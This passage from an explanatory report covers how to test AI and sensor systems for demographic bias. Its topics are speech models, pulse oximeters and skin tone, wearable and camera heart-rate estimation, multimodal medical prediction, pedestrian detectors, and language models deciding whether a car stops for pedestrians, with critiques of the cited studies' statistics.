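Most models called almost everyone moderately competent and recommended average pay, so the low scores for candidate reviews don't prove fairness either. Four of the models had an accent score of exactly zero. A realistic hiring test would need candidates whose answers differ in quality, so that there is a basis for rating them differently.

### Whether multiple-choice scores predict longer answers

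Many speech tests use multiple-choice questions because they are easy to score. Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, used this format and found that models were fairly robust to the speaker's gender. This finding can be compatible with VIBE's despite the apparent contradiction, because a model can answer a factual question correctly for everyone and still suggest different hobbies to women and men. Similarly, the models that received photographs differed far more in their stories than in their exam results.

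In *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025) examined whether performance on such questions carries over to other tasks. For each of three open speech models, they trained small sets of added weights to make the model always choose the stereotypical, the anti-stereotypical or the neutral option. In one question, a male voice says, "I am going to be late", and the text explains that a nurse and a doctor spoke on the phone because "he" was late. The model has to say who was late, and the anti-stereotypical answer is "the nurse".

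After training, the models did this almost perfectly on new questions from the same test, but the behaviour transferred only partly to a different multiple-choice test. One model, LLaMA-Omni, had learned to choose the neutral option on the first test. The second test had no neutral option, and more than 70 percent of the time the model added a fourth answer, "None of the above". It had apparently learned to reject the choices it was given rather than to answer without bias.

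The researchers then gave the models four longer tasks: advising someone who cries after work, suggesting a career, deciding on a promotion and salary, and writing a bedtime story. Training a model to choose anti-stereotypical options modestly shifted some measures in the intended direction, such as how strongly it endorsed a speaker for leadership, but had no clear effect or an unintended one on others. A developer who reduces bias on a multiple-choice test therefore cannot assume that the model's career advice has improved.

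The experiment is less informative about models not trained this way. Training on a narrow set of questions may teach a model a trick for those questions, while the biases it learned from ordinary data may be more consistent across tasks. To test this directly, researchers would have to check whether the scores of many unmodified models agree across the two formats. The longer tasks also used only ten male and ten female synthetic voices, so the study could have missed moderate effects. Its results are a good reason to test longer answers separately, but they do not prove that multiple-choice scores are useless.

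### Why the speech results differ

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from how much freedom the task leaves the model. A factual question has one right answer, and a capable model will usually give it to anyone it can understand. A request for advice has many reasonable answers, which can differ in detail. When the model has to invent a person or guess what a stranger likes, even a weak association with a voice can change its answer. The studies measured different things, so they can find very different amounts of bias without contradicting each other.

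The number of speakers explains much of the rest. A single unusual speaker has little influence on VIBE's groups of 43 women and 48 men, but in the cloning experiment one voice is half of an accent group. Cloning makes every voice say exactly the same words, with no background noise from different rooms, but it may also weaken an accent or add artefacts. When Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues asked the models to name the accents in their experiment, 95 percent of the answers were "mainstream US English". The models may be poor at naming accents, or the clones may have sounded more American than the original speakers. Listeners who know the accents could settle this quickly, but the checks on the clones used only software.

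A tester can combine the strengths of both approaches by recording at least a few dozen people per group reading the same realistic requests. A tester who can afford 2,000 recordings will learn more about accents from 100 speakers reading 20 requests each than from ten speakers reading 200 each. The tester should then shuffle speakers between groups, as Lin and colleagues did, to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. Also sending the model a transcript of each recording would show whether any remaining gap comes from the sound of the voice or from the words the model recognized.

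## Testing body sensors and combined medical data

A body sensor can pass a wrong number to a language model, just as a speech recogniser that mistranscribes accented speech passes on the wrong words. A wrong number is harder to spot than a garbled sentence. Testers of medical and fitness models therefore need to check the sensors as well as the model.

### Why skin colour affects an optical reading

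A pulse oximeter is a clip that estimates how much of the haemoglobin in a person's blood is carrying oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through a fingertip and measures how much comes out the other side. Blood that is rich in oxygen absorbs less red light and more infrared light than blood that is low in oxygen. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the finger, so the light at the detector pulses slightly. The device compares this pulse with the steady light level for each colour:

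R = (red pulse / steady red light) / (infrared pulse / steady infrared light)

It then converts R into a percentage using a curve the manufacturer made by testing volunteers' blood. A common textbook approximation is 110 − 25 × R, so an R of 0.68 gives 93 percent and 0.92 gives 87 percent.

Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, absorbs more of the red light than of the infrared. This absorption causes some error, even though in theory its effect cancels out because melanin dims the pulse and the steady light by the same proportion. Less light reaches the detector, so noise makes up more of the signal. The device's red light also covers a range of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs some more than others, which slightly changes the colour that reaches the blood. If most of the volunteers had light skin, the curve will fit darker skin less well.

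In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood samples from hospital patients. Among readings between 92 and 96 percent, which would not usually cause alarm, the true oxygen level was below 88 percent in 11.7 percent of cases for Black patients and 3.6 percent for White patients. The study grouped patients by recorded race, so it does not show how the error varies with skin tone.

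### What US regulators ask for

In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended, but did not require, that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. Sleep Review describes an analysis of the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears a device. Only 25 percent of summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 search terms for race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1 percent before the recommendation. Some manufacturers may have run such tests without mentioning them in the summary, in which case buyers cannot see the results.

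The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) proposes stricter tests. According to MedTech Dive, it recommends at least 150 participants, spread across three skin-tone groups. The FDA wants testers to use both the ten-tone Monk scale and a measurement called the individual typology angle:

angle = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180/π

An instrument measures the skin's lightness (L) and its position between blue and yellow (b). The angle calculated from these two values is higher for lighter skin. With this method, no rater has to match a person to a swatch.

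The FDA's pulse oximeter guidance was still a draft in April 2026, and even the final version would not be binding. The draft excludes general wellness products that the FDA does not review, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*. A health assistant that uses oxygen readings from a wellness device may therefore depend on a sensor that no regulator has checked for skin-tone bias. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* summarises a commentary by Michael Lipnick and colleagues, who call the draft a great step forward but warn of unintended harm unless the FDA refines it.

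Manufacturers have begun to advertise better sensors. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports an error of 1.6 percent across diverse skin tones. The figure is a root mean square error:

error = √(average of (reading − blood value)²)

A single root-mean-square error can hide a large difference between groups. If the error were 1.2 for four fifths of the participants and 2.6 for the rest, the overall figure would still be about 1.6. Squaring the errors also removes their direction, which matters because a reading that is too high can hide an illness, while one that is too low can cause a false alarm. Testers should therefore ask for the average signed error in each skin-tone group.

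### When the model sees only the number

A language model often receives no information about how a sensor produced its reading. In *The Multimodal Paradox*, for example, Sampath, Pratheesh and colleagues (2025) converted patients' vital signs to text before their model processed them. Suppose two patients' records both list an oxygen saturation of 93 percent, which is correct for the first patient, but the second patient's true level is 87 percent. The model has no basis for treating them differently, so it gives both the same reassuring advice.

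The usual bias test, which changes only the patient's race in the record, would miss this problem because the model would give the same answer both times. But if the model reassured everyone with a reading between 92 and 96, then at the rates Sjoding and colleagues found, it would wrongly reassure about 117 of every 1,000 Black patients with those readings and 36 of every 1,000 White patients.

A test can also miss the error if its correct answers come from the same device. If the test defines "low oxygen" as an oximeter reading below 90, it counts the second patient as healthy and the model's advice as correct. The correct answers have to come from a method that doesn't share the fault, such as a blood test.

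With blood values available, a tester can run every case twice, once with the oximeter's reading and once with the blood value in its place. The difference shows how much of the gap comes from the sensor:

gap due to the sensor = gap with device readings − gap with blood values

Suppose the model's miss rate for urgent cases is 12 percentage points higher in one group when it receives device readings, but only 3 points higher when it receives blood values. The sensor then accounts for 9 of the 12 points, and retraining the language model to ignore race would not remove those 9 points.

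A good test is whether the model flags a reading that doesn't fit the patient's symptoms. If someone has an oxygen reading of 94 percent but also has blue lips and can't finish a sentence, the model should warn that the reading may be too high and advise urgent care, whatever the person's race. Lowering the reading by a fixed amount based on race would be wrong for many patients, because the error differs between people and between devices.

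### Heart rate from a wrist or fingertip

Fitness bands also measure pulses of light, but most shine green light into the skin and detect what reflects back. Melanin absorbs green light strongly, which weakens the signal. Heart rate readings should still be less vulnerable than oxygen readings, because they depend only on the timing of the pulses, not their size. The main danger is that the software fails to distinguish the pulse from noise, especially when the wearer moves.

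In *FairTune*, Panchumarthi, Kataria and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when developers adapt a pulse-signal model to a new setting. They used PPG-GPT, which is similar in design to a language model but was trained on more than 200 million pieces of pulse signal, mostly from critical care. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) to estimate heart rate from one of three datasets: wristband recordings of daily activities, fingertip recordings made with a phone camera, or recordings from intensive-care monitors. They then tested it on one of the other two.

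Fine-tuning reduced the average error by 74 to 80 percent, but the original model was very inaccurate and the remaining errors were still large. On the wristband data, the error fell from 89.5 to 17.6 beats per minute. The median heart rate was about 85, so the original model did about as badly as one that always answered zero. On the intensive-care data, the error after fine-tuning was 24.7, while always answering "90" would give an error of about 18, judging by the spread of heart rates. Models trained and tested on the same dataset did much better, with errors between 4.3 and 9.9.

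Panchumarthi and colleagues compared the errors for women and men and tried three ways to reduce the difference. The table shows this difference in beats per minute.

| Training data → test data | No correction | More weight on the smaller group | More weight on the group with larger errors | Removing gender information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wristband → phone | 2.36 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Wristband → intensive care | 0.80 | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.16 |
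| Phone → wristband | 6.99 | 6.86 | 7.12 | 7.15 |
| Phone → intensive care | 0.85 | 0.86 | 1.90 | 0.89 |
| Intensive care → phone | 4.93 | 3.76 | 2.03 | 4.85 |
| Intensive care → wristband | 6.75 | 7.59 | 7.33 | 8.01 |

In three of the six rows, all the corrections increased the gap, once by as little as 0.01, although the researchers write that the corrections consistently reduced it. Some of the reductions are also undesirable. When the model moved from intensive-care data to phone data, putting more weight on the group with larger errors cut the gap from 4.93 to 2.03. But it did so by raising the error from 16.2 to 36.1 for men and from 21.1 to 37.9 for women, which made the model useless for both.

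Larger models also did not reliably make the gap worse, as the researchers conclude. Going from 19 million to a billion parameters widened it in three of the six transfers and narrowed it in the other three.

The large gap on the wristband data may come from men's heart rates varying more than women's, rather than from the sensor or the model's treatment of gender. The middle half of the men's heart rates ran from 73 to 110, compared with 73 to 97 for the women. A model that predicts values close to the average will make bigger errors for whichever group varies more. Comparing women and men at the same heart rate and during the same activity would show whether a gap remains. *FairTune* did not examine skin tone, so its results don't show whether fine-tuning fixes the optical problem.

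### Heart rate from a face video

A camera can detect a person's pulse because the colour of the face changes very slightly with each heartbeat. *PhysLLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines this technique with a DeepSeek language model of 1.5 billion parameters. A conventional network first extracts a rough pulse signal from the video. A second model, LLaVA, generates a written description of the face and lighting in the middle frame. The language model then uses the rough signal, the visual features and the description to produce a cleaner pulse signal.

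Xie and colleagues tested PhysLLM on videos of people with Fitzpatrick skin types III to VI. The average heart rate error was 5.0 beats per minute for type III, 4.7 for type IV, 5.0 for type V and 5.7 for type VI, the darkest. This is weak evidence for the expectation that darker skin makes the task harder, because the dataset has only 33 people, about eight per type, and one person with an irregular pulse could change the order. The root mean square error, which gives large mistakes more weight, was highest for type V (11.1) and the same for types IV and VI (8.5).

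The skin-tone results also don't match the main result. PhysLLM's overall error on the same dataset was 4.4, lower than its error for any of the four skin types. An average can't be lower than all of its parts, so the two tests must have used different recordings or different people. Without results for types I and II, we can't tell how much worse PhysLLM does for the darkest skin than for the lightest.

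The written description is another possible source of bias. According to Xie and colleagues, LLaVA's descriptions include details such as the person's gender, so the heart-rate estimate could depend partly on a demographic cue unrelated to the pulse in the video. A tester could check this by keeping the same video, replacing "woman" with "man" in the description and seeing whether the estimate changes.

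### Why a second sensor has to fail differently

Radar offers another way to measure heart rate. It sends out radio waves and detects the tiny movements of the chest, and melanin does not affect it. In the simplest form of fusion, the system takes a weighted average of the two estimates. If w is the weight on the camera, then

combined gap = w × camera gap + (1 − w) × radar gap

where "gap" means the difference between two groups in average signed error. Suppose the camera's estimates are right on average for people with light skin and 4 beats too high for people with dark skin. Adding a second camera with the same fault leaves the gap at 4, whatever the weights. Adding a radar with no gap, and giving it equal weight, cuts the gap to 2.

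The choice of weights can undo much of that benefit. If most people in the training data have light skin, the camera will appear very reliable during training, and the system might give it a weight of 0.9. The gap would then be 3.6. Real fusion networks are more complicated than a weighted average, but they can also learn to rely on the sensor that works best for the majority.

The same principle applies to random errors. Averaging two equally noisy sensors reduces the noise by about 29 percent if their errors are unrelated, and not at all if their errors are identical. Two sensors that fail differently will also disagree when one is wrong, so the system can request another measurement. But sideways movement disturbs radar, so it may work less well for someone with a tremor. Adding radar could reduce a skin-tone gap but create a gap between people with and without a movement disorder.

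*CardiacMamba* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested a network that combines the two sensors. The data came from six 30-second recordings of each of 91 volunteers, of whom 28 had light skin, 49 medium and 14 dark. The table gives average errors in beats per minute.

| Method | Input | Overall error | Difference between light and dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysNet | Camera | 8.06 | 2.22 |
| Older signal-processing method | Radar | 13.51 | 1.32 |
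| Earlier fusion network | Both | 1.12 | 0.67 |
| CardiacMamba | Both | 0.96 | 0.26 |

CardiacMamba has the smallest difference in error between skin tones, but the radar may have contributed little to that. The camera-only version of CardiacMamba had an overall error of 1.2, far below PhysNet's 8.06, so most of the improvement in accuracy came from better video processing. Wu and colleagues give no skin-tone result for that version, so we can't tell how much the radar reduced the difference. The difference is also about 27 percent of the overall error for CardiacMamba and 28 percent for PhysNet, so it may have shrunk only because all the errors did. Smaller errors still help people with dark skin, but they are not evidence that radar corrects a problem specific to dark skin.

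The figure of 0.26 is very uncertain because there were only 14 dark-skinned volunteers. Even if every recording counted as an independent case, the 95 percent interval would extend about 0.8 beats on either side, enough to include both zero and the earlier network's 0.67. The small sample probably also explains the gap of 1.32 for radar alone, which melanin cannot have caused.

Wu and colleagues also switched off one sensor at a time. Without the radar, CardiacMamba's error rose only from 0.96 to 1.2. Without the camera, it rose to 11, about twice the 5.2 of a version that used only radar from the start. The network relies mainly on the camera, so it is weakest where a second sensor would be most useful, such as in a dark room. They did not break these results down by skin tone, but a tester would need to, because a camera receives the least light from dark skin in dim conditions.

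### Whether more medical data makes predictions fairer

Sampath and colleagues used two collections of US hospital records to test whether adding more types of data makes predictions both more accurate and fairer. The model predicted whether an emergency patient would be admitted in the first collection, and whether a patient would need intensive care within 24 hours in the second. Separate models turned X-rays and heart recordings (ECGs) into written reports. A text encoder processed these reports together with the patient's other records, and a fusion network made the prediction.

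Sampath and colleagues report that accuracy rose on both collections as they added modalities. On the first, the gap between the shares of White and non-White patients predicted to be admitted also grew. On the second, fairness improved. They conclude that the effect of an extra modality on fairness depends on the data.

That conclusion is plausible, but neither result supports it well. On the first collection, the researchers started with a model that used only X-rays, and its AUC was 0.513. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who was admitted above one who wasn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The X-ray model predicted admission for nearly everyone, so its gap in outcome rates was close to zero, and almost any useful information would have widened it. Correctly predicted admissions are a better measure here, and by that measure fairness first fell and then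 improved as the researchers added more data.

On the second collection, they inferred better fairness from rates that rose as they added modalities. But two groups' rates can both rise while the distance between them grows. The results for single modalities suggest that this may have happened:

| Input | Intensive-care patients correctly flagged, White | Intensive-care patients correctly flagged, non-White | Gap |
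|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | 10.3% | 8.1% | 2.2 points |
| Vital signs | 69.4% | 56.5% | 12.9 points |

Vital signs were the most useful input and had the largest gap, both by a wide margin. The model missed 31 percent of White patients who needed intensive care and 44 percent of non-White patients. A difference of that size could lead to deaths, though Sampath and colleagues describe the disparities as minimal. Oximeter errors may be part of the cause, since vital signs normally include oxygen saturation. Differences in illness or in how often staff took measurements may also contribute, and the study did not try to separate these causes.

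### Fusion methods designed to be fair

In *MultiFair*, Zubair, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a different way of training could help. Their method tracks how quickly the network learns from each modality and how well it does for each group, then takes larger training steps where progress is slow or a group is behind. They compared it with simple fusion, which joins the outputs of two encoders, and with models that use a single modality. The first two datasets concern glaucoma, an eye disease. One pairs a 3D retinal scan with a flat image of the retina, and the other pairs a flat image with clinical notes. The table gives AUC as a percentage for the strongest single-modality and simple-fusion models.

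| Data and method | Asian | Black | White | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D scan alone | 85.10 | 80.47 | 83.32 | 4.63 |
| Both images, simple fusion | 85.48 | 80.54 | 82.63 | 4.94 |
| Both images, MultiFair | 89.04 | 83.15 | 85.97 | 5.89 |
| Notes alone | 93.66 | 89.39 | 85.97 | 7.69 |
| Image and notes, simple fusion | 93.20 | 89.15 | 88.81 | 4.39 |
| Image and notes, MultiFair | 94.36 | 91.08 | 91.33 | 3.28 |

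Adding a second image of the same eye barely changed the results. Adding an image to the notes improved the results for White patients by almost three points and barely changed them for the other groups, so the gap shrank. Zubair and colleagues write that simple fusion doesn't reduce disparities, but that is true only of the first dataset. The difference fits the principle that a second input helps more when it contains different information, though two datasets are too few to prove it.

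MultiFair improved the result for every group on both datasets, but increased the largest gap on the first. Whether that counts as fairer depends on the measure. When the researchers set each model to raise a false alarm for 10 percent of healthy patients, MultiFair detected 66.8 percent of cases in Asian patients, 67.7 percent in Black patients and 66.0 percent in White patients. These rates are closer together than those of simple fusion, which ranged from 58.0 to 62.5 percent. A hospital has to choose a threshold for false alarms, so detection rates at that threshold are more useful to it than AUC. Zubair and colleagues trained separate models for gender and race, so a hospital that runs only one of them can't assume it will get both sets of results.

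The third dataset contains chest X-rays. Adding a side view to the front view left the best simple model's AUC almost unchanged (78.9 before, 78.7 after), probably in part because only about 17 percent of cases had a side view. MultiFair reached 80.7. The gap between women and men was below half a point for all three models, but the dataset has no race labels, so the test could not detect a racial gap.

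Hooman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME*, gave more weight to the modalities that gave more equal results across groups. They used demographic data, clinical measurements and notes from 33,721 intensive-care patients. Their disparity score measures how far each group's error rate is from the overall rate, averaged over age, ethnicity and insurance type, so a lower score means more equal error rates.

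| Prediction | Notes alone | All data, equal weights | FAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.82 | 1.39 | 0.44 |
| Long stay | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Mechanical ventilation | 1.98 | 3.11 | 2.77 |

For two of the three predictions, combining all the data with equal weights was less fair than using the notes alone. FAME had the lowest disparity for deaths and long stays, but the notes alone had a lower disparity than FAME for ventilation. On a second measure, which compares true and false positive rates, FAME was the fairest for all three.

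Several details make FAME's results hard to trust. It predicted long stays perfectly from the first 24 hours of data, which is so unlikely that information about the outcome had probably leaked into the input, so its fairness score for that task means little. The "ventilation" label covers 90 percent of the patients and appears to include people who only received oxygen. The method also judges each modality's fairness with a small classifier that never learns the task, so the classifier's errors may reveal little about the modality. The more useful finding for a tester is that more data can make a model less fair. This finding comes from the comparison between notes alone and equal weights, which does not depend on that classifier.

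All of these medical models are specialised classifiers, so they are weak evidence about how GPT-6 or Gemini 4 would handle the same records. A tester has to run the comparison on the model people will use.

### Each sensor alone, together and with one missing

The same procedure works for a wristband and for a hospital record.

1. **Get independent right answers.** Use blood samples for oxygen and an ECG for heart rate. Record each person's skin tone with an instrument if possible, along with the device, the lighting and what the person was doing.
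2. **Test each sensor without the model.** For every group, report the average signed error and the share of errors large enough to change a decision. Count people rather than recordings when calculating uncertainty.
3. **Give the model one modality at a time.** Then replace the reading with the independent value and repeat, to separate the sensor's errors from the model's.
4. **Combine the modalities.** Compare each group's result with the best result that group got from a single modality.
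5. **Remove one modality at a time from the combined system.** Don't retrain it first, because a sensor that fails in use gives no warning.
6. **Repeat the removal in the pattern that occurs in practice.** Sampath and colleagues removed modalities at random, but note that real patients may lack tests because they can't afford them.

The last step can reveal a gap between groups that random removal would miss. Suppose a model makes errors for 10 percent of patients with a scan and 20 percent of those without one, whatever their group. If 10 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B have no scan, the error rates are 11 percent for A and 14 percent for B. Removing scans at random would raise both groups' error rates equally, so the test would show no difference.

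Suppose a tester applies the procedure to a system that uses a camera and a radar to detect dangerous heart rates, and finds these shares of missed cases:

| Input | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Camera-only system | 8% | 20% |
| Radar-only system | 15% | 15% |
| Combined system | 6% | 12% |
| Combined system, radar missing | 9% | 24% |
| Combined system, camera missing | 18% | 18% |

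The combined system is the best choice for both groups while both sensors work, even though the radar-only system has no gap between the groups. But when the radar fails, the combined system misses more cases among people with darker skin than the camera-only system would. The developer could fix this without retraining by switching to the camera-only system whenever the radar signal is lost. Switching to the radar-only system when the camera fails would also cut missed cases from 18 to 15 percent in both groups.

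## Testing road scenes and robots

A self-driving car can fail to detect a pedestrian, or it can detect them and still not stop. A specialised network usually handles detection, but some developers now use general-purpose language models to decide what the car does next. The two failures need separate tests, because a language model that treats everyone fairly still can't respond to a child the detector missed.

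### Whom detectors miss

Researchers test a detector on street photographs in which annotators have drawn a box around each pedestrian. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of these pedestrians the detector fails to find.

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured it for eight detectors on four datasets. They labelled pedestrians by apparent gender and as children or adults, and used existing skin-tone labels for the one dataset that had them. The table shows averages across the eight detectors.

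| Comparison | Lower miss rate | Higher miss rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Adults, 23.8% | Children, 43.9% | 20.1 points |
| Gender | Men, 20.3% | Women, 21.5% | 1.2 points |
| Skin tone | Darker, 29.7% | Lighter, 30.1% | 0.4 points |

The detectors' miss rate was 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults, which the researchers describe as "20.14% higher". In relative terms, the detectors missed children 85 percent more often than adults.

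All eight detectors missed children more often than adults, by 12.7 to 30.0 percentage points. The size of this gap doesn't reliably show which detector is safest. CSP had the smallest gap but missed 50 percent of children. Faster R-CNN had a larger gap, 20.8 points, but was much better at detecting both groups, missing 26 percent of children and 5 percent of adults.

Children take up less of the picture than adults, and detectors have trouble with small objects. Li and colleagues show that children and missed pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes, but they did not compare children with adults of the same height in pixels. That comparison would show whether a sharper camera could close the gap in detection between children and adults, or whether detectors also need more children in their training data.

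The average gender gap was not statistically significant overall. The detectors missed women and men about equally often by day, but at night they missed 36.6 percent of women and 33.2 percent of men, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors. The skin-tone result is less certain because it rests on 789 darker-skinned people from a single US dataset. Three detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often than darker-skinned people, by 2.2 to 3.9 percentage points.

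Combining day and night images also hides part of the age gap, which was 22.5 points by day and 25.5 at night, but only 20.1 overall. The published rates imply that about 26 percent of the adults but only 12 percent of the children appeared in night images, where detectors miss more people of every age. Night images therefore raise the adults' overall miss rate more than the children's, which narrows the gap. Testers should compare groups under the same lighting before they calculate an average.

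The average age gap was almost the same in rain (21.6 points) as in dry weather (21.3). Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce age bias, because three detectors no longer had a significant gap in rainy images. But the children's miss rates in rain are all multiples of five percent, which suggests that the test included only about 20 children. With so few, even a large gap may not be significant.

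### Older and newer detectors

The age gap has persisted through a change from older methods to deep learning. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, found that all 24 leading methods on an earlier benchmark missed children more often than adults. Gender differences were not significant.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) examined other reasons why detectors miss people. It tested eight detectors, including three versions of the newer YOLOv12, on about 195,000 pedestrians. The detectors did worse when people had their legs together, held their arms straight or were visible from the side. The side-view result is worrying because people crossing in front of a car usually have their side to it. Hidden hips, knees and ankles also caused more misses than a hidden head or upper body.

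Khoshkdahan and colleagues did not compare demographic groups, but pose could confound studies that do. If the children in a dataset stand still more often than the adults, part of the gap between the two groups may come from pose rather than age.

They also show how much a miss rate depends on the confidence threshold, which testers choose. A detector gives each box a confidence score, and the system discards boxes that score below the threshold. As the threshold rose from 0 to 0.75, ALFNet's miss rate rose from 7 to 61 percent and Cascade R-CNN's from 1 to 11 percent. A miss rate reported without its threshold is therefore a poor guide to how a car would perform. Gaps between groups can also change with the threshold, so testers should use the same threshold as the car.

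### How the choice of images can reverse a skin-tone result

Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, tested a detector called DETR on photographs from FACET, which has skin-tone labels on the ten-tone Monk scale. They darkened the photographs artificially to imitate poor light. The results changed with the selection of images:

- On the full dataset, DETR found people with lighter skin more reliably at every level of darkness.
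- With 1,000 randomly chosen images per skin tone, lighter skin still had a general advantage in how many people DETR found, but there was no clear difference in its confidence.
- When the researchers kept only images in which everyone had the same skin tone, DETR found people with darker skin more reliably.

The full dataset has far fewer people with dark skin, so its results for them are less certain. Equal samples remove that imbalance but leave some uncertainty. If a detector finds 80 percent of people and there are 1,000 people of each skin tone, chance alone could produce a gap of about 3.5 percentage points between two tones.

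Sample size does not explain the reversal. Pathiraja and colleagues suspect that DETR distributes its boxes and confidence unevenly when people with different skin tones appear together. Alternatively, the filter may have removed more crowded scenes for one group than for the other. The following invented numbers show how that could happen.

| Group | Found when alone | Found in a crowd | Share who are alone | Found overall |
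|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 90% | 60% | 80% | 84% |
| Darker skin | 92% | 62% | 40% | 74% |

The detector is slightly better for people with darker skin in both crowded and uncrowded images, but appears ten points worse for them overall because more of them are in crowds. Removing the crowded images reverses the result. A tester can check for this by comparing people at similar distances in scenes with similar numbers of pedestrians.

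Neither study clearly shows that darkness makes people with dark skin harder to detect. In FACET photographs that annotators had labelled as dimly lit, DETR performed about equally well for lighter and darker skin, and its advantage for lighter skin appeared in the well-lit photographs. In Li and colleagues' data, the average skin-tone gap at night favoured darker skin by 3.2 points but was not significant.

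Pathiraja and colleagues also used Carla, a driving simulator, to keep the town and weather the same while changing the pedestrian. Gender and skin tone made little difference, but DETR was worse at detecting children. The skin-tone comparison used only one character per tone, so it can't rule out an effect. The result for children is more convincing because it agrees with the studies of real photographs. DETR's confidence scores were about the same for children and adults close to the car, which also suggests that children's size in the image matters.

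Fog reduced the largest detection gap between body sizes from 9.5 to 5.0 points, but only because DETR became worse at finding everyone, so a smaller gap in bad weather does not mean that children are safer.

### What each road sensor adds

Cameras record colour and texture, which help a system recognise objects, but they need light. Lidar measures distances precisely by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. It works in the dark, but few pulses reach a small or distant person.

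Radar measures distance and speed, and it works in darkness and fog. However, pedestrians reflect much less of the signal than cars do, according to *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021). Radar systems also often have trouble detecting stationary objects, so a pedestrian waiting at the kerb is hard to detect.

Thermal cameras usually show a clear human outline but lose details such as clothing, as *Multispectral Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2016) explains. They can also miss people behind glass or in heat-insulating clothes, according to *Causal Mode Multiplexer* (2024). Adding a colour camera does not always solve this. *MSCoTDet* (2024) reports that detectors that use both cameras learn to rely on heat, because nearly everyone in their training data gives off a visible heat signal. They then miss people who are plainly visible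 in colour.

Combining sensors helps most when they fail in different situations, as with medical sensors. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) tested how far this is true of cameras and lidar by running a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same scenes and recording which pedestrians each one found.

| Detected by | Share of pedestrians |
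|---|---|
| Both | 28.4% |
| Camera only | 13.7% |
| Lidar only | 20.8% |
| Neither | 37.1% |

The camera detector missed 57.9 percent of pedestrians and the lidar detector 50.8 percent. If their failures were unrelated, both would miss the same pedestrian about 29 percent of the time. They did so 37 percent of the time, so they tend to miss the same people, probably because those people are far away or partly hidden. These rates also include people a detector found but put in the wrong place. For a person about 70 centimetres across, an error of about 40 centimetres counts as a miss.

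Small objects such as traffic cones and bicycles were more likely than cars and trucks to be visible only to the camera. Detecting children may therefore depend more on the camera than detecting adults does, but Cao and colleagues did not compare demographic groups.

No published study appears to measure gaps in pedestrian miss rates by gender, race or skin tone before and after fusing road sensors. The nearest evidence concerns age. Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, measured average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards correct detections and penalises false alarms. Adding a camera to lidar raised the score for adults from 86.9 to 89.2 and the score for children from 0.1 to 32.1.

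The score counts a child as detected only if the system labels them as a child, so lidar's low score does not mean that lidar alone misses nearly all children. The fusion method of Ma and colleagues only filters and relabels the lidar detector's results, so it cannot recover a child whom that detector missed. The improvement must come from better labels and fewer false alarms. Those are still useful if the car predicts children's movements differently from adults', but they don't show that fusion narrows the gap between how often children and adults are missed.

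### Understanding the scene

After a car detects someone, a language model may have to work out what they are doing. In *AutoTrust*, Hua, Gao and colleagues (2024) asked six models, including GPT-4o-mini, questions such as whether a person in a picture was riding a bicycle. Most models were about equally accurate for women and men, and some were slightly less accurate for men. The pictures were not counterfactual pairs, so differences in the scenes may have affected the results.

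In another test, Hua and colleagues added a sentence about the driver, such as "The ego car is driven by a young person", before asking about the scene. The driver's age does not affect whether a traffic light is red, so any consistent change in accuracy is a fault. Among the six models, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy varied most with the driver's gender, and the accuracy of Dolphins, a model trained for driving, varied most with age and race.

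### Whether the car stops

FairYield, a benchmark from September 2026, tests whether language models would stop for a pedestrian. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 23,812 real street images, each with one annotated pedestrian, to create one test with text and another with pictures.

For the text test, the researchers chose images in which a pedestrian was close to the car and began to cross in the next frame. Qwen3-VL wrote a description of each scene. The researchers removed any mention of the pedestrian's gender and discarded descriptions that implied the car had to stop, which left 3,157 scenes. They made many versions of each scene by adding one or two characteristics, such as "female", "Muslim" or "blind". Qwen-3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o then decided whether the car should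 stop.

- **Qwen-3** had by far the largest differences. Its median stopping rate across groups was about 70 percent. It stopped for 61 percent of women, compared with 92 percent of pedestrians whose gender the text did not mention, and for only 10 percent of people described as paralysed.
- **Llama 3.1** stopped at least 99.6 percent of the time for every disability label except "paralysed", for which the rate was 95 percent.
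- **Mistral** stopped for 98 percent of women and 97 percent of men. It stopped less often for several groups defined by age or disability.
- **GPT-4o** stopped almost every time. It stopped slightly more often for Jewish pedestrians than for Muslim, Christian or Sikh ones, and even differences of half a point were significant.

All four models stopped less often for paralysed people, which is the most consistent result. A model may treat a paralysed person as unable to cross, even though the text describes them as about to do so, and that mistake would be dangerous for a wheelchair user.

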